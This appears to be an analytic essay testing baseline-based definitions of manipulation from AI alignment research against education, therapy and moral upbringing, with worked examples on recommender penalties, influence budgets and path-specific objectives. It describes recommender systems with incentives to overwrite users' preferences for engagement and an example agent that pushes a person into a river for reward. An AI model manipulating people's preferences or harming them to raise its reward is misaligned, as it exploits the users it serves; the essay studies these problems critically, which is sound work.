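# Education, therapy and moral upbringing as counterexamples to baseline definitions of manipulation

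## What a baseline definition of manipulation is, and which practices test it

Manipulation is a form of influence that differs from both rational persuasion and coercion, and the word usually implies blame. It is hard to define because much of the influence that people welcome resembles influence that they condemn. For example, a teacher might spend a school year bringing a twelve-year-old boy who is bored by mathematics to love it. Over the same year, a recommender system, the software that picks which videos a user sees next, might bring him to love gambling videos. Both influences changed what he cares about in ways he didn't ask for and wouldn't have managed alone, and by the summer he is happy with both changes. Most people would still approve of the teacher's influence and object to the recommender's.

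Designers of AI systems mostly want to avoid building in judgments about what is worth loving, although the obvious way to separate the cases is to judge that mathematics is and gambling videos are not. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call it an "unenviable task" to write down which preferences users should have. They note that there may be no well-defined ethical ranking of, say, a person's possible political views, or it may be unethical to put one into code. Even where a ranking is possible, one may not trust the designers to describe it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also admit that "we don't know what good shifts are", and propose that a system stay close to changes that people already have some reason to trust.

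Ignoring preference change doesn't solve the problem either. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, so a recommender that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to move users towards the easier ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still do well on the usual engagement measures, as long as the user kept watching. Designers therefore want a test that flags the gambling recommender without anyone having to judge whether gambling is worthwhile, and comparison with a baseline looks like such a test.

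### Baselines and the changes they measure

A baseline is the state, or course of change, with which we compare a person's actual beliefs and values to judge an influence on them. The hardest cases concern value change, a change in what a person cares about for its own sake. If a boy learns that there are infinitely many prime numbers, his beliefs have changed. If he takes up calculus because he learns that engineering courses require it, he has found a new way to pursue a goal he already had. His values have changed once he wants to work on a proof because he likes proofs.

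In practice, preferences are hard to separate from moods, biases and mistakes. Software that learns preferences from behaviour picks up all of these, so an unskilled chess player can look like someone who is trying to lose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore models them together. In its notation, θ is a person's cognitive state, which covers everything in them that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including beliefs, moods and values. R_θ is the reward function that θ produces, which scores possible outcomes. π_noop is the inaction policy, which always does nothing. An afternoon of geometry scores low under the bored boy's R_θ and high under the R_θ of the enthusiast he becomes. The formalism leaves open which score should count, and each kind of baseline is a different way of choosing.

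A natural-shift baseline is the way a person's preferences would develop if the influencing system or person did nothing or acted at random. Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from an ideal user who can see all content and fully controls how their own tastes develop. No such user exists, so they approximate the ideal with a recommender that chooses at random. They also consider a cruder baseline, the person's initial preferences, under which any change is suspect. That baseline fails because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes do them good.

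A counterfactual baseline is what a particular person would have believed or wanted had a given action not occurred, or had they known the relevant facts. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act uses such a baseline. As reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it prohibits certain subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Farquhar and colleagues similarly use a default action to protect what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that an AI system should not use as a means to its goal. A natural-shift baseline is strictly speaking counterfactual too, but it removes the influencer entirely, while the baselines described here remove only a single act or piece of ignorance and leave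 the rest of the person's life unchanged.

An endorsement baseline is the person's own judgement of the change, made beforehand, afterwards or under idealised conditions such as full information and enough time to think. Two terms from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) help describe this judgement. Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have, and preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences form. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has a meta-preference. If he would accept being argued out of the desire but would refuse hypnosis, he also has a preference-change preference.

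The schoolboy is a problem for all of these baselines. Without the teacher he would have stayed bored, and without the recommender he would not have taken up gambling videos, so both influences depart from the natural shift. A baseline that removes only the decisive lesson or video gives the same result. He would reject both changes if asked in September and approve of both if asked in June. Baselines that supply missing facts or ideal reflection are more likely to separate the teacher's influence from the recommender's, but someone must decide which facts are relevant and what good reflection is. Franklin and colleagues note that this choice itself depends on meta-preferences, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives and not in calm deliberation.

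### Accounts that do without a baseline

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly look at how an influence works rather than how much it affects someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; March 2026 version) sorts most accounts into three rough groups.

The first view is that manipulation bypasses reason. If this means bypassing reason entirely, the definition covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which the target notices and thinks about. If any non-rational influence counts, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule, which few people would call manipulative. The second view is that manipulation is trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other faulty mental state. Shakespeare's Iago fits this well,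 but peer pressure and charm offensives need not involve a trick. The third view is that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, though most of its defenders hold only that some manipulation takes this form. Other philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, and Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept.

Work on AI also draws on these accounts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a bypassing definition, on which the manipulator influences a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason. But researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

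A baseline gives engineers something to measure, and nobody has a comparable measure of trickery. Before deploying a system, engineers can estimate how far it would move people from a reference path, and they can penalise that distance during training.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which excludes a system that hits on a manipulative move by chance. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. If they know about the influence, it is persuasion on this account when they meaningfully assent to it and coercion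 when they do not. Baselines belong to the harm axis, because one way to define harm is to compare how a person fares with how they would have fared had the action not happened.

The teacher is not obviously better than the recommender on the first three axes. She plans the change in the boy more deliberately than most recommenders could, and she may well keep the plan from him, since children rarely warm to a puzzle when told it is meant to make them enthusiastic. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. By design, it has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. A rule that treated all intentional influence as manipulation would therefore count this system as manipulative. They also note that a person can consent to influence, for instance by asking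 a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

Much therefore depends on how harm is judged, and the paper is sceptical that a baseline can avoid value judgments about it. The paper argues that a baseline hides those judgments in the design. Suppose users left to themselves would drift towards more polarised politics. A natural-shift baseline would then treat that drift as safe and a system that moderated it as suspect.

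### Four practices that change people on purpose

The practices that test these definitions are schooling, psychotherapy, the moral upbringing of children, and invited conversion, in which a person asks someone else to guide a change in their religion or whole outlook. In each, one party sets out to change the other and knows more about either the subject or the process of change, so the person being changed cannot fully check what is happening. Most people accept these practices enough to pay for them or, in the case of schooling, to make it compulsory.

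AI researchers already rely on that acceptance. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems that may be built mainly for their beneficial influence. Franklin and colleagues contrast manipulation and induced addiction with learning and "character planning", which they class as acceptable because people bring them about in themselves. That description fits an adult taking an evening class better than it fits a young child.

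One practice alone would not be enough to test the definition, because the people in each start with different preferences, values and degrees of consent. Pupils have preferences but often no say in their education. A client in therapy has agreed to treatment without knowing exactly where it will lead. A small child has hardly any settled values against which to measure a change. A convert has asked for the change but does not yet hold the values by which he will later judge it.

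### What a counterexample has to show

A criterion for manipulation can produce a false alarm, where it counts an acceptable influence as manipulation, or a miss, where it lets a manipulative influence pass. The objectives that designers choose for AI systems can fail in the same two ways. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for AI systems that can change people's preferences. They found that each one either errs towards influence that people would object to or is too cautious, in many settings allowing the system only to do nothing.

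How serious a false alarm is depends on how the criterion is used. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose their baseline as a screen, where a large departure calls for further investigation, and they accept that the method will penalise some safe policies. False alarms are a drawback to weigh when judging a screen, whereas a single clear one is enough to show that a definition is wrong. Even a screen is useless for testing a tutor, though, if every successful lesson sets it off.

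A counterexample of this sort also assumes that the practice is legitimate in its ordinary form. A critic can reject that assumption and answer that schools do manipulate children, and that adults have just grown used to it. A milder reply draws on Cohen, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation is not even typically bad. On that view, good teaching could count as manipulation without being wrong. This protects the definition but removes designers' reason for wanting one, because they would need a further test to tell them which manipulation to prevent. The first reply is consistent, but few people who hold it would be willing to close the schools.

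Cases of manipulation that a definition fails to include need equal attention, and they can occur even when the outcome is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers to her and improves her capacity for critical self-reflection. She is better off and may well be grateful, but the teacher still manipulated her. A criterion that excluded cases where the person is grateful would miss this one.

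All four practices have abusive forms. A school can drill children in the ruling party's line, and a therapist can keep a client dependent for the fees. Parents can frighten a child into obedience. A religious group can welcome a seeker and then cut him off from everyone he knew. Exempting education or therapy as a whole would prevent false alarms but miss these abuses. A usable criterion has to separate legitimate from abusive cases within each practice, which is one form of what the researcher Nora Ammann calls the problem of legitimate value change.

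The AI Act distinguishes good therapy from bad by using existing medical standards, not a baseline. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban on manipulative AI, the ban should not affect psychological treatment of a mental disease that follows the applicable law and medical standards, such as explicit consent by the patient or a legal representative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that AI systems in general meet the norms of their social roles instead of matching anyone's preferences. The recital has no parallel provision for schooling or upbringing. Consent would be an awkward test there anyway, because the representatives who would consent for a child are usually the parents, who are also the ones exerting the influence in moral upbringing.

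## Natural-shift baselines tested on schooling

A natural-shift baseline treats the way a person would develop without interference as safe. Schooling is a severe test for this baseline because schools exist to change how children would otherwise develop. Few nine-year-olds would come to care on their own about fractions or the rights of people they have never met. The baseline comes from research on recommender systems and suits them better, since most people who open a video app are not asking it to change what they care about.

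### Safe shifts and the distance from them

In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item of content as a list of the same length, x_t. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the user's engagement with the item, x_t · u_t. A user who scores high on cookery and low on sport engages more with a recipe video than with a football match.

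The authors then look for "safe shifts", ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be especially harmful. One is the user's initial preferences, u_0, held fixed for the whole period, and the other is the natural shift under a random recommender. If π is the policy of the recommender under examination, its distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe ]

Here x_t is the item the user chooses at time t under π, u_t^π is what the user has come to prefer under π, u_t^safe is what they would prefer under the safe shift, and E is the expected value. The calculation starts with how much the user enjoys what they chose, given their current tastes, and subtracts how much they would have enjoyed it with the tastes they would have under the safe shift. The distance is large when a system serves things the user likes now but would not have liked under the safe shift.

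To train a recommender that stays close to the safe shifts, the authors subtract a weighted distance for each of them from engagement. The terms rearrange into

E[ x_t · u_t^π + ν₁ (x_t · u_0) + ν₂ (x_t · u_t^rnd) ]

where u_t^rnd stands for the preferences that the random recommender would have produced, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer sets. A recommender now scores well only if its choices suit three versions of the user: the present one, the original one and the one who would have developed under random recommendations. The authors describe this as hedging their bets about the value of a change in preferences.

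The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. These users tended to drift towards the tastes they expected their feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a system could gain engagement by steering users towards those tastes. Averaged over 1,000 simulated trajectories, a recommender that learned to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement. The same choices scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural preferences, for a total of 6.33. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, but the scores by initial and natural preferences rose to 6.21 and 4.57, and the total rose to 16.05.

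The penalised recommender's higher total is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that sum. The more informative findings are that the penalty reduced engagement by roughly 30% and that the method was feasible without access to the simulation's true rules. When the researchers trained on a model of users learned from past clicks instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher, 15.52 to 3.36. But the simulation included no users who would have benefited from leaving the natural path, as many pupils in a school do.

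### A pupil, a tutor and a games feed

Suppose the simulated user is the bored twelve-year-old, whose interest in (maths, games) starts at (0.2, 0.8) and would drift to (0.25, 0.75) if he saw a random mix of both. A tutor who shows him only maths brings him to (0.7, 0.3). At the end of the course each item is pure maths, so x = (1, 0) and the distance per step is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. A system that shows him only games leaves him at (0.2, 0.8). Each item is pure games, so x = (0, 1) and the distance is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. On this measure, the tutor's influence is nine times as suspect as the games feed's.

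The table adds two more tutors, one outstanding and one so tedious that the boy ends up liking maths less than before. The last column gives the penalised objective with equal weights on its three terms, as in the simulation.

| What the boy sees | Interest in (maths, games) afterwards | Distance from natural shift | Engagement alone | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games only | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.35 |
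| Maths, ordinary tutor | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Maths, outstanding tutor | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Maths, tedious tutor | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The outstanding tutor scores higher than the games feed on engagement alone, but much lower once the penalty is included. No tutor could score above 1.45, which is the score for a boy whose interest in maths has reached 1. Two of the three terms measure her lessons against the tastes of a boy who has never had them.

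The tedious tutor gets the lowest, and therefore best, distance because the formula keeps the sign of the difference. The distance grows only when someone comes to like what a system gives them, and it turns negative when they come to dislike it. This makes sense for recommenders, where the worry is that a system will make its users easier to please, but in a classroom it counts against any teacher whose pupils start to enjoy the subject.

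### Influence as any departure from inaction

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues generalises the idea beyond recommenders. Its natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁ and so on, that the inaction policy π_noop would produce. A policy π influences a person if it produces any other distribution:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

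The definition ignores size and direction, so one lesson that leaves a pupil slightly more likely to enjoy fractions counts as influence, as does a year of propaganda. This is reasonable as a definition of influence, and the paper does not claim that all influence is bad. It becomes a problem when a designer tells a system to respect the natural evolution, as two of the objectives compared in the paper would do.

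The natural-shifts objective scores each action with the reward functions the person would have had at that moment under inaction, weighted by their probability. A tutor with this objective may teach, but it earns nothing for the enthusiasm it creates, because its lessons are still scored by the reward function of a boy who was never taught and stayed bored. The constrained real-time objective uses the person's actual reward function at each moment, but it admits only policies that leave the whole natural evolution of those reward functions unchanged, which rules out every lesson that works. The paper acknowledges that both objectives give up on helping people improve on their natural development. Under the constrained version, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples.

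The natural-shifts objective also doesn't reliably keep people on the natural path. The authors adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He does nothing about it and would hate the life if he had it, but left alone, he would keep the ambition. An assistant that serves his undisturbed preferences will therefore push him to become a poet and keep him writing even though he is miserable.

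Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the ban with an allowance. They compare the average preference state that a policy π would produce at time t with the average under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible if the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within an influence budget B, and if Δ(t) never exceeds a cap, δ_max. Some teaching is now permissible, which is a real improvement on the constrained objective. How much depends on two numbers that the authors deliberately leave open.

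The way the budget adds up also counts against good teaching, because lessons that last use up more of it than lessons that pupils forget over the summer. Suppose the gap between the boy's interest in maths and its natural level widens evenly over ten months, from zero to 0.45. The monthly gaps add up to about 2.5. The total stays there if he loses interest as soon as the lessons stop, but it rises to about 7 if he still loves maths ten months later, since each of those months adds another 0.45.

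Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment. With a cap of 0.3, the tutor would have to stop once the boy's interest reached about 0.55, however slowly she had raised it. Since the formula compares averages, a course that was equally likely to make a pupil love or loathe a doctrine could count as no shift from the baseline.

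Their best answer for schools is to change the baseline, and they suggest that it might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. If a good human tutor would have brought the boy to 0.65, an AI tutor that brings him to 0.7 is only 0.05 away, and the false alarm disappears. But a human tutor isn't part of anyone's natural development. Somebody chose that comparison because they already thought the tutor's influence was good. An AI system that copied a bigoted tutor would also have a distance of zero from the baseline that tutor set.

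### Evidence that schooling changes values

So far the example relies on the assumption that schooling changes what pupils value, as well as what they know. That assumption needs evidence, because schools might attract or retain children who already hold certain views, and new curricula often coincide with wider political change.

A Chinese textbook reform offers unusually clean evidence. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced a new high-school politics curriculum, province by province, after a ministry document had asked for schooling that would give students the "correct" values and outlook on life. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. Students from the same province who had started high school a year apart could have studied different politics courses. The researchers compared the gap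 in views between such cohorts with the gap between the same cohorts in provinces where the curriculum had not changed between those years. This removes fixed differences between provinces and any drift in opinion that affected all students of a given age.

Students who had studied the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of unrestricted democracy. These views shifted by around 10–20% of a standard deviation. The median persuasion rate was 8%, meaning that of every hundred students who would not otherwise have held a view the government wanted, about eight came to hold it. Some students answered almost four years after leaving school, and the effect was similar for older and younger cohorts.

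The reform had no statistically significant effect on ethnic or national identity, and attitudes to the environment moved, if anything, away from what the government wanted. Only 18.6% of undergraduates took part in the survey, although a follow-up among students who had ignored the first invitation found effects in the same direction for eight of twelve groups of questions. Peking University has a reputation for liberal and critical students, so the effect may have been larger elsewhere, but it may have been smaller among pupils who had learned the textbook less thoroughly.

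The study compared students who got the new textbook with students who got the old one, which also came from the state. This limits its use for a natural-shift baseline, because the 10–20% measures the difference between two politics courses and leaves open how far either moved students from the views they would have formed without a course. Cantoni and colleagues mention an experiment in Kenya that comes closer, in which some young women had access to more schooling than others. Researchers found effects on the women's political and social views but could not trace them to anything in particular that the schools taught. In Catalonia, researchers compared cohorts with different exposure to a school reform, but the reform had changed both the language of instruction and the content.

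These studies support the premise of the counterexample, since schooling does change political attitudes, sometimes by design. They also show how hard it would be to find the natural path, because a country with compulsory schooling has no ordinary group of untaught children to observe. A random curriculum, the closest equivalent to a random recommender, would hardly help. Algebra depends on arithmetic, so a child given lessons in random order would learn very little, and this badly taught child would be the "natural" baseline.

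### Teaching and indoctrination at the same distance

Critics of the Chinese reform would call it indoctrination, and Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can effectively indoctrinate students. They also see "a brighter side" to the results, which support the hope that schools can teach civic values and help a democracy to work. The effect sizes fit both descriptions, so something other than effect size must distinguish indoctrination from civic education.

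Philosophers of education have looked for a criterion of indoctrination since the 1960s. *The Problem of the Criteria of Indoctrination* starts from a definition close to the bypassing account of manipulation: to indoctrinate is to get beliefs or attitudes into a student's mind while bypassing her free and critical deliberation. The hard part is recognising when a teacher has done this. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, sorts theories by whether their criterion is the content of the teaching, its method or its outcome, and other writers add the teacher's intention.

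Content is the easiest criterion of indoctrination to apply. On this view, a teacher indoctrinates by passing on certain kinds of doctrine, such as disputed political or religious ones. But a class can examine a disputed doctrine openly, and a teacher can drill pupils in an undisputed truth until they can't imagine questioning it. Peace education is an awkward case because its teachers firmly believe that peace is better than war.

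Under a method criterion, whether teaching counts as indoctrination depends on how it instils beliefs. The Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026) describes one version, on which indoctrinators instil beliefs "with no regard for argument or evidence". That fits much propaganda, but it also fits how most children learn their times tables. In the Chinese reform, officials wanted more discussion in class and less memorising, yet students who had used the new textbooks reported much the same teaching practices as those who had used the old ones. So if the new course was indoctrination because of its method, the old one probably was too.

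The philosopher Ivan Snook held that a teacher indoctrinates by teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. This definition rightly excludes ordinary teaching of the times tables, because a good teacher would be delighted if a pupil asked why seven eights make fifty-six. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argues that indoctrination does not require such an intention, and complains that the debate over method, content and intention neglects the learner's experience. A sincere teacher can pass on dogma from her own schooling without intending her pupils to believe it regardless of the evidence, and they may still end up no freer to question it than if she had intended that.

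Outcome theories therefore concern how pupils hold their beliefs afterwards. Lang (2009) quotes J. P. White's demand that children should believe something only once they see good grounds for it, and notes that Harvey Siegel does not require what the teacher says to be true. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argue that indoctrination is wrong because it produces closed-mindedness. These accounts have the advantage of allowing a teacher to begin with rules and habits, as long as the pupil can later ask for the reasons and act on the answer.

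Two classes' trust in local government could rise by the same amount over a year under different teaching methods. In one class, pupils read audit reports, interview a councillor and write essays on a recent scandal. In the other, they recite the councillor's achievements and lose marks for doubting them. Both classes started with the same level of trust and would have drifted the same way if left alone. Their distances are equal because the formula uses only what the pupils chose, what they now prefer and what they would have preferred. The distances therefore do not distinguish the two teaching methods.

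Measuring open-mindedness as well would reveal a difference between the two classes, but the baseline would still treat their changes alike. The cognitive state θ in the 2024 paper is broad enough to include how readily a pupil gives up a belief when the evidence turns against it. On this measure, one class has become more open-minded and the other less. If the natural pupil sits at 0.5 for open-mindedness, the class that rises to 0.8 has moved as far from the baseline as the class that falls to 0.2. To prefer the first, a designer must decide that open-mindedness is good, which is the kind of value judgement the baseline was meant to make unnecessary.

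The Chinese results suggest that real cases will often be mixed too. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new ones were more likely to know that elections for village heads exist. Their attitudes may have shifted partly in response to these facts and partly in response to passages meant only to persuade. Cantoni and colleagues do not separate the two effects, and a measure of total distance could not separate them either.

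### When the natural course is the harmful one

A natural-shift baseline also produces misses. Suppose a boy's hostility towards a minority is 0.3, and his older friends and the videos they share will raise it to 0.7 by the time he is sixteen. A teacher notices, brings in a speaker, sets a novel, argues with him after class, and keeps him at 0.3. Measured as an absolute gap, her distance from the baseline is 0.4, while a school that ignores the problem has a distance of zero.

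So far this is another false alarm. But suppose a recruiter for an extremist group takes the friends' place. He flatters the boy, lies to him about crimes that never happened, and brings him to 0.7 at the same pace the friends would have. Because the boy's preferences change exactly as they would have anyway, the recruiter has not influenced him at all under the 2024 definition, which makes this case a miss.

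Kanwal and Tran concede much of the point. They consider a no-intervention baseline appropriate for limiting manipulation, but insufficient where people's existing paths already involve discrimination, addiction or violence, because intervention may then be needed to preserve a person's agency. The recruiter shows that the baseline can also fail to limit manipulation, because a manipulator can push people further in the direction they were already heading. This problem arises because the "natural" path in these models excludes only one influence, so a pupil's natural path is still shaped by his family, friends and phone. A random recommender is no more neutral, because its choices depend on what the library contains. A child too young to have settled preferences also lacks a starting point for the baseline.

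Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise the random baseline on different grounds. They find its reasoning promising, since some shifts deserve a penalty, but point out that users welcome others, even when the recommender caused them. They argue that "[c]ausal analysis alone won't cut it" for telling these apart, and that a system must learn which preferences people want to have. This in effect replaces the natural-shift baseline with an endorsement baseline, which helps little with the boy, since he may be quite content with his hostility.

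### The cost of caution for a system that teaches

Carroll and colleagues can answer most of these false alarms by saying that they proposed a deliberately cautious screen, not a definition of manipulation. This is a strong reply for recommender systems. A recommender is meant to find things that people like, so a policy that greatly changes what they like is unusual and worth a reviewer's time.

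An alarm that detects change is less useful for tutors, because they are meant to change their pupils. Imagine a hundred AI tutors, ninety honest and ten that indoctrinate, with an alarm that goes off at a distance of 0.2 from the baseline. Sixty of the honest tutors and all ten of the others change their pupils enough to set it off. Reviewers must then find the ten bad cases among the seventy by examining methods and outcomes, as they would have done without the alarm. The thirty tutors that pass are the ones whose pupils learned to care about nothing new. The same conflict arises in trials of AI tutors, where the hoped-for result is a large gain over the comparison group.

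Using the distance as a penalty during training, which the 2022 paper also proposes, does more harm than using it as an alarm. A reviewer who receives an alarm can recognise a good lesson and let it through. A penalty acts before anyone has seen the lesson, so the system learns to teach less, or to teach only what pupils already half like. The paper warns of an extreme form of this problem, in which blindly minimising the distance from initial preferences would give a system that actively tries to keep people as they are.

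The framework allows a whole family of safe shifts, so a designer could add the paths of pupils who had good teachers. With enough of these paths, the mathematics tutor would pass. To choose them, though, the designer would have to know which teachers were good, and she could not work that out by measuring distance from the natural path.

A natural-shift baseline also wrongly counts therapy as manipulation when an adult overcomes a lifelong phobia, since the fear would probably have stayed without treatment. It likewise counts a rabbi as manipulating a woman who asks to be prepared for conversion, even though she asked for the change.

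## Counterfactual baselines tested on psychotherapy

Many depressed people recover without treatment, so a therapist can't take credit for every client who gets better. Researchers deal with this by comparing treated clients with people on a waiting list. A counterfactual baseline for manipulation makes the same comparison, and treats an influence as suspect if the client would not have come to certain beliefs or values without it. Therapy should suit this baseline better than most practices, since researchers have spent decades estimating what happens to people without therapy.

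### Three ways to remove an influence

Suppose a depressed accountant believes his colleagues despise him. In the sixth of twelve weekly sessions, his therapist suggests he test the belief by asking two of them to lunch. They come and enjoy themselves, and by the end of the course he no longer thinks anyone despises him. What he would have believed otherwise depends on which part of the story we remove.

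If we remove only the suggestion about lunch, he still has the rest of the course and probably gives up the belief a week or two later. A comparison that removes a single action therefore shows almost no influence. It may show just as little for every other session, although the whole course changed him a good deal. The same comparison would also understate the influence of a sect that sends a different friendly visitor every evening, because no single visit makes much difference.

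A baseline that removes the whole relationship avoids this problem. Ashton and Franklin describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues in which a recommender serves the preferences a user would have had if they had never used it. The recommender cannot alter those preferences, so it has no incentive to change the real ones. This is close to a natural-shift baseline and has the same drawback. A counselling program would keep serving the preference the accountant would have had without treatment, which is to eat lunch alone.

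A third possible baseline is what the client would have believed had he known the relevant facts. This suits the accountant's therapy best, because his colleagues don't despise him and he would know that if he were well informed. But many people in therapy already know the facts. Someone who is afraid of flying may know the accident statistics and still be unable to board a plane. He would be just as frightened if he were fully informed, so successful treatment moves him away from the baseline. Facts also cannot settle how much a person should care about his career compared with his parents.

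### Scoring an action without its effect on beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective is a precise version of the single-action comparison. It is a method for training AI systems, not a definition of manipulation, but it implies the criterion that a system should gain nothing by changing delicate state.

State is delicate if it is subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily make it worse. A depressed man's beliefs about himself seem to meet both conditions. Few designers could write down exactly what he should think of himself, and anyone who wanted to exploit him could easily do so.

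The next step is to check whether a system has an incentive to change the delicate state, using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the system's decision, through the things it affects, to its reward. If a path from decision to reward passes through a variable, the system can have an instrumental control incentive over that variable, meaning that it could change its reward by controlling the variable. A counselling program rewarded for lower symptom scores has such an incentive over a client's beliefs, because its sessions change the beliefs, which in turn change the score. Making healthier beliefs the goal would not remove the incentive, since the path to the reward would still run through the client's beliefs.

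The path-specific objective cuts the arrows that lead into the delicate state. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, Z_ā the delicate state that the default action would have produced, and U the reward. The score of a is then

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

The rest of the world responds to a, but the delicate state stays as the default action would have left it.

In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to collect the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores every option as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. It can respond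 to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them.

### A therapy that works entirely through beliefs

Suppose therapy would lower a client's symptom score by 8 points, entirely by changing his beliefs, at a cost equal to 1 point. Without therapy, the score would fall by 3. Ordinary scoring gives therapy 8 − 1 = 7 and doing nothing 3, so it recommends therapy. Path-specific scoring, with doing nothing as the default, evaluates therapy using the beliefs he would have had without it. His symptom score then falls by only 3 points, but the cost is still subtracted, so therapy gets 3 − 1 = 2. Doing nothing still gets 3, so path-specific scoring recommends doing nothing.

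The table adds a sleep programme that helps without affecting his beliefs, and a cheap, careless therapy that leaves him more hopeless than before.

| Option | Actual fall in symptoms | Cost | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Good therapy | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Sleep programme | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Careless therapy | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

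A program trained on the last column would choose the sleep programme, which is harmless but helps the client less than therapy. It would also choose careless therapy over good therapy, because the two differ only in price once their effects on his beliefs are excluded.

Farquhar and colleagues anticipate the general problem that a system may still change delicate state as a side effect, even after their method removes its incentive to do so. They therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be like this, because most people can think critically when others pull them in many directions. A man's beliefs about himself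 are much less stable if he takes every careless remark as proof that he is worthless.

Therapy would still score lower than doing nothing under a different default. If the default is good therapy, the calculation uses the beliefs of a treated client whatever the program does. Therapy then scores 7 and doing nothing scores 8, because doing nothing gets the same benefit without the cost. Doing nothing also scores higher if the calculation holds the client's beliefs fixed as they are today. When two options differ only in their cost and their effect on delicate state, the one with the lower cost always scores higher.

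The objective worked better in the paper's simulation of a recommender system. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, although even random recommendations caused some drift. But a recommender, unlike a tutor or a therapist, can do its job without changing people.

A school lesson that only changed what pupils believe or care about would rank below a free period. A rabbi preparing a convert would get no credit for the convert's new faith.

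### What happens to people without treatment

*Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (2013) used a statistical model to combine 19 waiting-list trials and observational studies. Among adults recruited from primary care, an estimated 23% of untreated cases remit within three months, 32% within six and 53% within twelve. The rates were higher among children and adolescents and lower in waiting-list samples. The studies probably included too many mild and moderate cases, so the figures may not hold for severe depression. An analysis by Posternak and Miller, reported in *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, found that about 20% of untreated people recovered within 2–20 weeks, while symptoms fell by 10–15%.

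A health service can use averages like these to judge whether therapy works, but they cannot show what would have happened to a particular client without therapy. If he recovers in the tenth month, nobody can know whether he would have been among the 53% who recover within a year anyway. The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. If he would have recovered by June without help, therapy that cures him in January makes a large difference in February and perhaps none by July.

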